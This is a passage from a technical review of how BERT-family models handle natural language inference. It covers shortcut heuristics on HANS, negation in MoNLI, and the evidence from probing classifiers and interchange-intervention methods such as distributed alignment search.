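In the first three rows, entailment predictions fell much more on pairs where entailment was the wrong answer than on pairs where it was right, so BERT did get better at telling them apart. On the subsequence pairs, they fell by similar amounts, 14 and 18 points, so most of that gain comes from BERT predicting entailment less often in general. On passives, BERT got worse at telling the two kinds apart, and after the training change it predicted entailment more often where that was wrong than where it was right.

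Min and colleagues conclude that the swapped pairs led BERT to use abstract knowledge of syntax that it already had, and that it may lack this knowledge for passives. A cruder rule also explains much of this pattern. The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis keeps its words in the same order as the premise, and non-entailment if it rearranges them. The premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" puts "saw" before "presidents", but the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists" puts it after, so the rule correctly predicts non-entailment. It also gets the swaps and the examples with prepositional phrases and relative clauses right.

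With passives, by contrast, the hypothesis that keeps the shared words in order is the one the premise does not entail. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but it does entail "The managers helped the senators", which rearranges the words. The subsequence and constituent pairs keep the order by design, and accuracy on them improved little. Word order does not explain every result, since accuracy on sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" rose from 2% to 50%. Still, the experiment is better evidence that BERT started to use word order than that it started to use grammar.

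The passive examples are also the strongest evidence for representational inadequacy. Adding 1,215 training pairs with passive sentences left accuracy on the non-entailed HANS passives at 1%.

### Reweighting and filtering the existing data

Adding examples requires knowing which shortcut to counter. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to weaken thousands of word cues at once without writing any new pairs. In SNLI, for instance, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. They gave each pair a weight *q*, which determines how much it counts in training, and looked for weights that make every label equally common among the pairs that contain a given word:

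Σ *q* over pairs with the word and label *y* ÷ Σ *q* over all pairs with the word = 1/3

No set of weights achieves this exactly for all 3,866 words they used in SNLI, but the average deviation fell from 0.057 to 0.040. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the reweighted data, was still more accurate when a word came with its usual label than when it did not. The statistical evidence for this difference became weaker but remained overwhelming, with p-values of around 10⁻¹⁴. (A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance, not how large it is, so the bias may have shrunk more than this suggests.)

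One reason may be that the weights balanced single words but not sequences. Among 200 random two-word sequences from SNLI, the average deviation of the labels rose from 0.059 to 0.122, so a model could relearn the old cues through phrases. Another reason may be that a heavier weight makes the 13 unusual pairs with "nobody" count for more but does not make them more varied. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) similarly found that repeating the pairs that go against a cue reduced bias in recurrent networks trained on MultiNLI but did not remove it.

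On MultiNLI itself, reweighting made the average deviation worse, raising it from an already low 0.022 to 0.084. Single words are weak cues in this dataset, as the audits also found, so balancing them was unlikely to help much.

Filtering has worked better against word overlap. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) further trained a BERT model, already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on the pairs that a much simpler model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten. HANS accuracy rose by 8.4 points to 70.5%, and MultiNLI accuracy fell slightly. The method adds no new sentences, so MultiNLI must already contain evidence against the overlap heuristic that ordinary training mostly fails to use.

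However, such subsets are hard to find reliably. Bhargava and colleagues looked for them by selecting pairs on which a model had low confidence in the right label throughout training. RoBERTa-large did well on both MultiNLI and HANS when trained on about a quarter of the MultiNLI data, but it lost the HANS gain when they added another 13%. They found no subset that worked for BERT-base.

### Changing the network

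Bhargava and colleagues also tried three changes to the model, none of which helped:

- A *Siamese* network encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, so attention cannot match words between them. They hoped this would force BERT to learn more abstract patterns. With BERT-base, it scored 51% on HANS, and MultiNLI accuracy fell to 76.5% even in the better of two implementations.
- *Adapters* are small trainable layers inserted into a network whose pretrained weights stay fixed. BERT-base with adapters scored 51% on HANS, and BERT-large scored 57%, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning.
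- *HEX* tries to remove from BERT's final output whatever a simple model of word co-occurrence can also capture. HANS accuracy stayed at 51%, and MultiNLI accuracy collapsed to 56%.

If fine-tuning erased BERT's knowledge of grammar, keeping the pretrained weights fixed with adapters should have helped, but it did not. The evidence is limited because each adapter score comes from a single run and adapters also restrict what the network can learn. Zhou and Bansal had reduced bias with HEX in recurrent networks that compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. They expected HEX to be harder to apply to models like BERT, which compare the sentences through attention.

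Using a larger model helped more than any of these changes, but models with more weights did not always score higher. ALBERT-base, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, has 11 million weights and scored 67% on HANS, while BERT-small has 29 million and scored 50%.

### Negated pairs with new words

HANS does little to test negation. Geiger and colleagues took the SNLI-trained BERT that got 2.2% of the negated MoNLI pairs right and fine-tuned it further on some of those pairs. They then tested it on others to see whether it could learn that negation reverses the direction of entailment.

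The 1,202 negated pairs are split by vocabulary, with 1,002 used for training and 200 held out. The words that differ between premise and hypothesis in the held-out pairs are never the words that differ in the training pairs. For example, BERT might be trained on pairs that differ in words for people, instruments and food, then tested on pairs that differ in words for dogs and buildings.

Geiger and colleagues call such a test "hard, but fair". It is hard because the model was not trained on examples that replace the test words under negation. But the training gives the model what it needs to generalise, which makes the test fair. The model's high score on the plain pairs shows that it has learned how the test words are related, and the new training pairs show how "not" changes the same relation between other words.

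| Model | Trained on SNLI first | Pretraining | Negated pairs, new words | SNLI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | yes | yes | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT-base | no | yes | 96.7% | – |
| BERT-base | no | none | 62.3% | – |
| ESIM | yes | word vectors | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| ESIM | no | word vectors | 98.0% | – |
| ESIM | no | none | 35.5% | – |
| BiLSTM | yes | word vectors | 93.5% | 74.6% |
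| CBOW | yes | word vectors | 95.5% | 65.9% |

BERT learned the reversal from about 1,000 examples and lost only 0.3 points on SNLI, so the 2.2% did not reflect an inability to learn it. The knowledge of how words are related seems to come mainly from pretraining, because both BERT and ESIM succeeded without SNLI but failed without any pretraining. A BERT with random starting weights could not have learned that a pug is a dog unless that word pair or something like it appeared in training. Its 62.3% is still above the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that MoNLI has some artifacts.

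Geiger and colleagues still regard success on such a test as weak evidence of a model's internal structure. The scores are another reason for caution, because even CBOW, which discards word order, passed with 95.5%. A model can therefore pass without identifying which words "not" applies to.

A model may not need to detect "not" to pass the test. All the new training pairs are negated, so a model trained only on them can learn that the hypothesis follows whenever it has the more specific word. This rule involves no reversal and would be wrong on every pair without negation, but the test would not show that. The rule could explain the 96.7% that BERT reached without SNLI. ESIM and CBOW also became much worse on SNLI, which suggests that their general behaviour changed and not just their treatment of "not".

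The BERT model trained on SNLI first is the more convincing case. Because it kept its SNLI accuracy, it probably still handles plain sentences as before and has learned something specific to negation. Retesting it on the plain MoNLI pairs would check this more directly. The test is small, and dogs and buildings account for 152 of the 200 pairs. Geiger and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its score on the test pairs, so the figures may be slightly too high.

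### Missing ability and missing signal

When a little relevant training fixes a failure, the original training data probably lacked the needed signal, rather than the model lacking the ability. BERT's errors on swapped subjects and objects are the clearest example. Some copies get most of the swaps right with no extra data, and adding 405 training examples corrects the rest. The same explanation applies to BERT's failure to reverse a word relation under "not", at least for the short, similar sentences in MoNLI.

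BERT's failures on passive sentences are harder to explain. Its architecture can handle passives, since Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models fine-tuned directly on HANS pairs quickly reach 100% on the whole test. But no random seed helped much, and neither did adding about 1,000 passive sentences to the training data. Pretraining may not have given BERT a representation of passives that fine-tuning can easily use, or the added examples may have been too few or too unlike HANS. Both explanations are also possible for most of the subsequence and constituent pairs, which BERT can learn from examples built on the same templates but hardly at all from swapped sentences.

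In most of these experiments, BERT succeeds if it gives the right answers after training on examples chosen to teach them. This success does not show that a copy trained only on MultiNLI already had the same procedure and failed to apply it. The extra examples may have linked BERT's existing knowledge to the task, as Min and colleagues propose, or they may have built a new rule from that knowledge. The accuracy scores are consistent with both explanations.

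## What probes find in the hidden layers

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict one property, such as the relation between two words, from a model's hidden states. In a BERT model trained on MoNLI, probes can recover the word relation from almost every layer. In BERT models trained on MultiNLI, probes can recover the right label for many HANS pairs even though the models' own accuracy is at chance.

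These results show what information the hidden states contain. Showing that a model uses this information is much harder, and attempts to do so with probes have produced both false positives and false negatives.

### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the finished network with its weights fixed and record the hidden state *h* of a chosen token at a chosen layer for each example. A linear probe then learns a matrix *A* and a vector *b* that predict the property:

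label probabilities = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

If a probe predicts a property well from the hidden states of new examples, those states contain enough information to work out the property.

However, the probe may have learned the task from its own training data. A probe for parts of speech could learn to recognise each word and memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a category. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label that it keeps in all sentences, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

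In a test on ELMo, a recurrent language model from before BERT, a linear probe got 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of parts of speech and 92.8% of the random labels right, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising.

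Selectivity also depends on the network. The same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, probably because individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

### The word relation in a model trained on MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues probed the BERT-base model they had trained on SNLI and then on negated MoNLI pairs. They probed three tokens (CLS and the two words that differ between the sentences) in each of the 12 layers, for a total of 36 locations. One set of probes predicted *lexrel*, the word relation in INFER, and another predicted INFER's final answer. The table shows where the probes had both high accuracy and high selectivity.

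| Token | Word relation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | from layer 3 | from layer 5 |
| Changed word in the premise | from layer 1 | from layer 1 |
| Changed word in the hypothesis | from layer 1 | from layer 1 |

In layers 3 and 4, the CLS state contains the word relation but does not yet clearly encode the answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the relation there and then use it to compute the answer, the same order as in INFER.

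The other two tokens make this order less certain, because probes can read the answer there as early as they can read the relation. BERT could compute the answer at the changed words and copy it to CLS later. The delay at CLS would then reflect when the answer arrives there rather than when BERT computes it.

A probe could also guess the relation from one word. If the hypothesis contains "flowers", the premise probably has the more general word, although a word like "dog" can be on either side. MoNLI has only 69 distinct hyponyms, and Geiger and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same pairs, so a probe could have learned which words tend to be the specific ones. A probe that had learned only that would still look selective, because it would do badly on their control task, which assigned labels to inputs at random.

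Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that probes reveal correlations and cannot settle whether BERT uses the relation. The result also can't be extended to BERT trained on MultiNLI alone, since the model they probed was also trained on about 1,000 examples of the reversal under "not".

### Word relations and contexts after training on MultiNLI

In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) used the NLI-XY pairs to run stricter probes on models that include two trained only on MultiNLI. One probe predicted whether the context was upward or downward monotone, and the other predicted the word relation. Always guessing the most common label would score 51% on the first task and 41% on the second. The probes' training and test examples shared no contexts or word pairs, and the control tasks assigned a random label to each word pair or each context.

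| Model | Fine-tuned on | Context, probe | Word relation, probe | Model's own accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI, then HELP | 84% | 76% | 81% |
| BART-large | MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| BART-large | MultiNLI, then HELP | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| BERT-base | SNLI, then HELP | 73% | 51% | 45% |

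RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI appears to represent how words are related but not to account for negation. Probes easily recover the word relation from its hidden states, but the type of context is hard to recover, which is consistent with the model's errors. After training on HELP, both the context probe and the model itself perform much better.

The other models fit this pattern less well. HELP raised BART's accuracy by 19 points but the score of its context probe by only 3, so BART may have learned to use information that it already had. In BERT, the context is more readable than in RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, yet BERT's answers are worse. (The BERT-base model in the group's later study of causal effects also did suspiciously badly, so this comparison may reflect a poor copy.)

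### HANS pairs at different stages of fine-tuning

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, used probes to find out when BERT adopts the overlap heuristics. They fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT-large on between 25 and 16,000 non-neutral MultiNLI pairs. They then probed the CLS state at layer 23 for the correct labels of MultiNLI and HANS pairs, and used a lower score on HANS as a measure of reliance on the heuristics.

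They used two probes. One was logistic regression, a linear classifier that learns from the right labels. The other was *contrast-consistent search*, a method without labels that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns each example into two texts, one that answers "yes" to the question of whether the hypothesis follows and one that answers "no". Exactly one of them is true. The probe assigns the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises

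(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both texts 50%. If the network represents truth in a consistent way, these two terms may be enough to find that representation. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the method can find some other prominent difference between the texts instead.

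| Fine-tuning pairs | Supervised, MultiNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MultiNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 MultiNLI and 8,000 HANS | 83% | 83% | 84% | 65% |

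(The scores after fine-tuning are averages of five runs. For the mixed training set, the paper's text gives 85% for the supervised score on HANS.)

Before fine-tuning, HANS is no harder than MultiNLI for the supervised probe, and a gap appears only after fine-tuning on more than 1,000 pairs. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that BERT acquires the heuristics in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. This is plausible, but the gap could also appear because fine-tuning on MultiNLI makes labels easier to read for sentences like those in MultiNLI and helps less with the artificial sentences in HANS, whatever rule the model follows. Testing a third dataset, with unfamiliar sentences but no word overlap, would help separate the two explanations.

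The supervised score on HANS also falls from 70% to 58% between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs and then recovers to 72%. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux repeated the experiment and got the same pattern, which they could not fully explain. The fall is smaller at layer 24, where the score after 8,000 pairs is 64%. The unsupervised scores can also be unstable. After 16,000 pairs, the five runs on MultiNLI gave 76%, 54%, 88%, 52% and 55%.

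The gap between the supervised probe's scores on MultiNLI and HANS opens late in the network. After training on 16,000 pairs, the probe scores at most 61% on MultiNLI in the first 19 layers, but 77% at layer 20 and 84% at layer 21. On HANS it scores 53% and 57% at those two layers, and the gap then narrows to between 14 and 18 points. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux infer that layers near the output contribute most to the heuristics. But a large gap could hardly have appeared earlier, because layers 20 and 21 are also the first where the probe can read the label of a MultiNLI pair.

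The model's own answers on HANS stay at about chance throughout, while the supervised probe gets up to 72% right. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take this to mean that the network retains relevant information that its decision rule does not use. Little of that information seems to come from MultiNLI, since the probe already scored 67% after only 25 MultiNLI pairs. The unsupervised probe scored 51% on the same states, which is about chance. Perhaps the states contain facts about sentence structure from which a probe trained on the right answers can learn to work out the label, which would not mean that the network itself "knows" the label and reports another one.

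All these models are early in fine-tuning, since 16,000 pairs are about 4% of MultiNLI's training set. The BERT-large models that Bhargava and colleagues trained on the full set did far better on HANS.

### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

A network can contain information that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with NLI models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained some networks only on MultiNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the label, and others on equally many ordinary MultiNLI pairs. For one recurrent architecture, probes then predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training.

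Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63%, still nearly equal and above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of letter strings. Probes could detect the letter well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. These networks were not transformers, but the problem is unlikely to be smaller for BERT, because its pretraining supplies far more information than word vectors do.

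Information can become easier for a probe to detect as a model relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained probes to detect whether all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise. They compared ordinary BERT-base models with eight debiased versions, whose training used a weaker second model to help discourage shortcuts.

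| BERT-base | Probe's accuracy at detecting complete overlap | Model's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | – |
| Pretrained only | 77% | – |
| Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 89% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on MultiNLI with debiasing | 91–94% | 53–75% |

Probes detect overlap more easily in the debiased models than in the ordinary one, yet the debiased models do better on HANS, so a probe's success does not measure reliance on overlap. This may be because a model has to detect complete overlap to predict entailment less readily for such pairs. For negation words in MultiNLI, however, better results on hard examples went with slightly less readable information.

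A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's answers get worse. *Amnesic probing* trains a linear probe, deletes the directions in the hidden state that the probe uses, and repeats this until no new probe beats guessing. The model's classifier then runs on the altered state. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the final CLS state on NLI-XY, where a correct answer depends on both the word relation and the context. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI and HELP.

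| Information removed | Probe's accuracy before | Probe's accuracy after | Change in the model's accuracy (initially 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 81% | 40% | +0.1 points |
| Context | 88% | 41% | −0.1 points |
| Both | 64% | 21% | +0.3 points |
| The correct label | 78% | 41% | −1.6 points |

In the last row, trying to delete information about the label from the hidden state leaves the score unchanged, even though the model needs that information to predict the label. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that an unchanged score is no evidence that a model ignores a feature. They suspect that the method deletes too few of the state's many dimensions and that the rest contain the same information. They describe the classifier as linear, which makes the result harder to explain, because a linear classifier that is still right 78% of the time is itself a probe that finds the label.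 However, RoBERTa's standard classifier includes a nonlinear step, which may partly explain the result.

They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had selected. The model's accuracy recovered quickly when they kept the directions for the word relation, but when they kept those for the context, it recovered not much faster than with random directions. This suggests that the models use the word relation, though the comparison is noisy, since as few as three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy.

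Removing a concept can also make a model appear to use it when it does not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained RoBERTa to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI pairs that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it could not learn those words as a cue. They then applied the same removal method to negation in the model's states. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the removal data, the model's accuracy eventually fell to chance. The negation probe had also picked up features of contradiction, so deleting its directions removed information the model needed. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the features of negation alone would give the probe perfect accuracy.

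Interchange interventions don't need a probe to determine what to delete, because they replace a whole hidden state with one that the network computed for another input.

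## Interventions on the variables of a logical procedure

An interchange intervention copies a hidden state from a network's run on one input into its run on another, to test whether the output changes as a given procedure predicts. These experiments are the best evidence that a BERT model can compute something like INFER. In a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI and then on MoNLI, swapping parts of one hidden state changed the label as INFER predicts almost every time. But the part that seemed to store the relation between two words may only store the words themselves. Every model in these experiments was also trained on examples built to teach logical relations, so the results do not extend to a model trained on MultiNLI alone.

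### How an interchange intervention works

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest illustration, a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, stores their sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the state at that location into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the state stores the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the state correlates with the sum but plays no part in the computation, a possibility that a probe cannot rule out, the output stays at 6.

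Geiger and colleagues had applied the same idea to MoNLI in 2020. In their example, one input is a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. Its *lexrel* is *reverse*, which "not" turns into *forward*, so the label is entailment. The other input has "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, so its *lexrel* is *forward*. If some state in BERT stores *lexrel*, copying that state from the pugs input into the run on the trees input should have the same effect as setting *lexrel* to *forward* there. The "not" still reverses the new value, so the label should change from entailment to neutral.

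The prediction uses the relation from one input and the negation from the other. This matters because a state might store BERT's final answer instead of the word relation. The table shows when the two possibilities lead to different labels.

| State copied from | Into the run on | Original label | New label if the state stores the relation | New label if it stores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
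| pugs → dogs | trees → elms | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| pugs → dogs | not trees → not elms | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| not pugs → not dogs | trees → elms | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| not pugs → not dogs | not trees → not elms | entailment | neutral | neutral |

Only swaps between a plain pair and a negated pair can distinguish a stored relation from a stored answer.

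For BERT to match INFER on a set of examples *S*, the following must hold for every *i* and *j* in *S*:

INFER with *lexrel*(*i*) → *lexrel*(*j*), run on *i* = BERT with *L*(*i*) → *L*(*j*), run on *i*

Here *L*(*i*) is BERT's state at location *L* on input *i*, and the arrow means "replaced by". The left side is INFER's usual answer for *i* if the two examples have the same word relation, and the opposite answer otherwise. Finding the right side requires an experiment.

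### Four subsets of MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues ran this experiment on the BERT-base model they had fine-tuned on SNLI and then on negated MoNLI pairs. Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations they had probed would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they tried a random selection of swaps at each location. They chose the most promising location, the layer 3 state above the changed word of the hypothesis, and ran a swap there for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples, about 7 million swaps.

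The equality did not hold throughout MoNLI, so Geiger and colleagues looked for subsets on which it does. They treated each example as a point in a graph and connected two points if swaps between those examples gave the results that INFER predicts. A set of points that are all connected to each other is called a *clique*, and within a clique BERT and INFER respond the same way to every swap. No efficient method is known for finding the largest clique in a graph, so they used a heuristic that drops the worst-connected examples one by one until only a clique remains. They found four separate cliques, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

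Together these contain 245 of the 2,678 examples, or 9%. The largest covers only 13 of MoNLI's 69 distinct hyponyms. Geiger and colleagues interpret this concentration as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning and is not random, and they conclude that BERT "partially embeds" a theory of word relations and negation.

The small cliques also count against a general procedure. In INFER, *lexrel* has the same two values for dogs as for trees, so the value from any pair can replace the value from any other. If BERT had such a variable at this location, all the examples would form a single clique. Finding several small cliques suggests that BERT's states are interchangeable only within limited groups of examples, although an incomplete search could also have split a larger clique into smaller ones.

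Geiger and colleagues chose the subsets after seeing the results of the swaps, and among 7 million results some agreement will turn up by luck. They estimated how much by supposing that a coin toss decides whether two examples are connected. The expected number of cliques of size *k* among *n* examples is then

C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose *k* examples, and the second is the probability that all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 connections between them are present. For 2,678 examples, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members is below 10⁻⁸, so coin tosses would practically never produce one with 98.

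However, coin tosses are a poor model of swaps that have no effect. INFER predicts no change when two examples have the same relation, so such a swap counts as a success for about half of all pairs. If no swap changed the label, all 1,339 *forward* examples would form one clique and all 1,339 *reverse* examples another. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only subsets that contain both relations, where some swaps must change the label.

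That requirement helps less than it may seem to. Suppose swaps between examples with the same relation never change the label, and a coin toss decides whether two examples with different relations are connected. A single *forward* example would then be connected to about half of the *reverse* examples, forming a clique of roughly 670 by chance. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how evenly a subset is divided between the two relations, as well as on its size. Geiger and colleagues report that many swaps in each subset changed the label, but a very uneven subset would have many such swaps too.

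Their criteria also don't require a subset to include both plain and negated pairs. If all the pairs in a subset were negated, BERT would match INFER even if the state stored the final answer, as the last row of the table shows. The state may store the final answer, because their probes could read it from the changed words as early as layer 1.

BERT may still match INFER on much more of MoNLI than these subsets. Geiger and colleagues tested only one location fully, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs. It might also use only part of a vector, in which case swapping all 768 numbers would disturb other information. The search for cliques could also have missed larger ones. So the result doesn't show that BERT lacks the procedure on the rest of MoNLI. A more convincing test would fix the subset in advance, for example all pairs about dogs and trees, or check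 the four subsets again on new sentences with the same nouns.

### Sentences with two quantifiers

The 2021 study used a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), whose artificial sentences all follow one pattern. The subject and the object each have a quantifier ("every", "some", "no" or "not every"), an optional adjective and a noun. An optional "does not", an optional adverb and a verb come between them. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread".

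A program based on MacCartney and Manning's natural logic assigns the labels. It works up from relations between words to relations between phrases and then between the sentences. It always treats two different nouns as unrelated, and does the same for verbs and adjectives. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can combine relations through several layers of quantifiers and negation and, unlike MoNLI, does not test whether the model knows that pugs are dogs.

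Geiger and colleagues used the hardest version, whose training set contains just enough information for a simple symbolic learner to solve every test example.

| Model | Accuracy on the MQNLI test set |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.5% |
| BERT-base, trained without labelled subphrases | 54.5% |
| BERT-base, without pretraining | about 49% |
| Network built around the sentence structure of MQNLI | 80.2% |
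| Sum of word vectors | 54.0% |
| BiLSTM | 46.3% |

BERT beat a network designed specifically for these sentences, but only with extra training examples. These were pairs of corresponding phrases from the two sentences, such as their object noun phrases, labelled with the relation between them. Without these examples, BERT did about as well as a model that just adds up word vectors. The training thus taught BERT directly to work out the relations that the interventions later tested for. That makes it less surprising to find them inside the network, though BERT could have learned to label isolated phrases without using the same relations when it labels whole sentences.

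For each type of phrase, Geiger and colleagues wrote a version of the labelling program that first computes the relation between the premise's phrase and the hypothesis's phrase, then uses it to find the label. They compared the effects of swapping values between inputs in this program and in BERT. In a simplified example, the premise contains "some happy baker" and the hypothesis "no baker". The premise has the more specific noun phrase, and the label is contradiction. If the program instead uses the relation from an input with "happy person" in the premise and "happy baker" in the hypothesis, where the premise is more general, the label should become neutral, because something can be true of some person and of no baker.

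BERT gets more than a tenth of the test pairs wrong, so it was unlikely to match the program perfectly. Geiger and colleagues again measured partial success with cliques. They sampled 1,000 examples that BERT labels correctly and ran a million swaps at each location, one for each ordered pair. They connected two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the labels the program predicts, and recorded the largest clique in which at least one swap should change the label. In a clique of 383, for example, BERT's label matches the program's on every swap.

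| Relation in the program | Largest clique in BERT | Largest clique in the BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 383 | 7 |
| Negation | 214 | 7 |
| Object adjective | 141 | 9 |
| Subject quantifier | 131 | 7 |
| Verb | 114 | 4 |
| Subject noun phrase | 67 | 10 |
| Subject noun | 55 | 12 |

The object noun phrase gave by far the best result, at layer 4 above the premise's object adjective. The BiLSTM never exceeded 25 for any relation, so the method does not find large cliques in every network. The interventions were much more selective than probes, which could decode the object noun phrase relation from nearly every location tested.

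BERT's results still only partly match the natural logic program. The program handles subject and object noun phrases in the same way, but the clique for the object is almost six times as large as the one for the subject. A model that had learned one general method for comparing noun phrases should not show such a large difference, unless it stores the subject relation somewhere the search didn't cover.

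Geiger and colleagues also tested rival programs in which the intermediate variable depends on one more word or on one or two fewer. None produced a clique of more than 383 examples, but some came close. When the variable also depended on the subject noun of the premise, which has no bearing on the relation between the object noun phrases, the clique still had 372 examples. When it no longer depended on the object noun of the premise, the clique had 338. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something at this location affects the label in an orderly way, but weaker evidence about which words it depends on. Also, because the test requires only one label-changing swap, a clique can qualify even if most of its swaps have no effect.

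### Swapping parts of a rotated state

Both studies swapped whole token states. A state of 768 numbers could store both the word relation and negation without reserving any numbers for either. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to deal with this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

They illustrate the problem with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two neurons:

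*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). To test whether *h*₁ stores the first input, one can run the network on (0, 1) and replace *h*₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If *h*₁ does store the first input, the network should now output "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false" and the test fails.

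The network contains both inputs, but each neuron mixes them. If we treat the two neuron values as the coordinates of a point, rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping one of these gives the right answer.

DAS searches for such a rotation in BERT's states. If *h* is the state that receives the swap and *h*ₛ is the state from the other input, the altered state is

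*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[*PRh*ₛ + (*I* − *P*)*Rh*]

The matrix *R* rotates a state, and *P* keeps a chosen set of the rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The altered state combines the chosen coordinates from one input with the remaining coordinates from the other, and *R*⁻¹ rotates the result back so that the rest of the network can process it. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, but not BERT's weights, to make BERT's labels after swaps match INFER's as often as possible. The share of swaps with matching labels is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which should be about 50% by chance when there are two equally common labels.

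Geiger and colleagues further fine-tuned a public BERT-base model, already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on 10,000 examples sampled from MoNLI. MoNLI has only 2,678 pairs, so many of these examples must have been repeats or variants. The model then labelled all of its training and test examples correctly. They applied DAS to the CLS state, whose value at the last layer determines the label. The table gives the results with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable.

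| Variables that the swaps target | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one word | 88% | 96% | 88% |

At layer 9, one set of 256 coordinates behaves like INFER's *lexrel*, and another set of 256 behaves like a record of whether the pair contains "not". Accuracy was still 96% when each set had only 64 coordinates. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the nearest alignment that uses individual neurons, accuracy fell to between 47% and 51%, so the information is evidently not stored in separate neurons.

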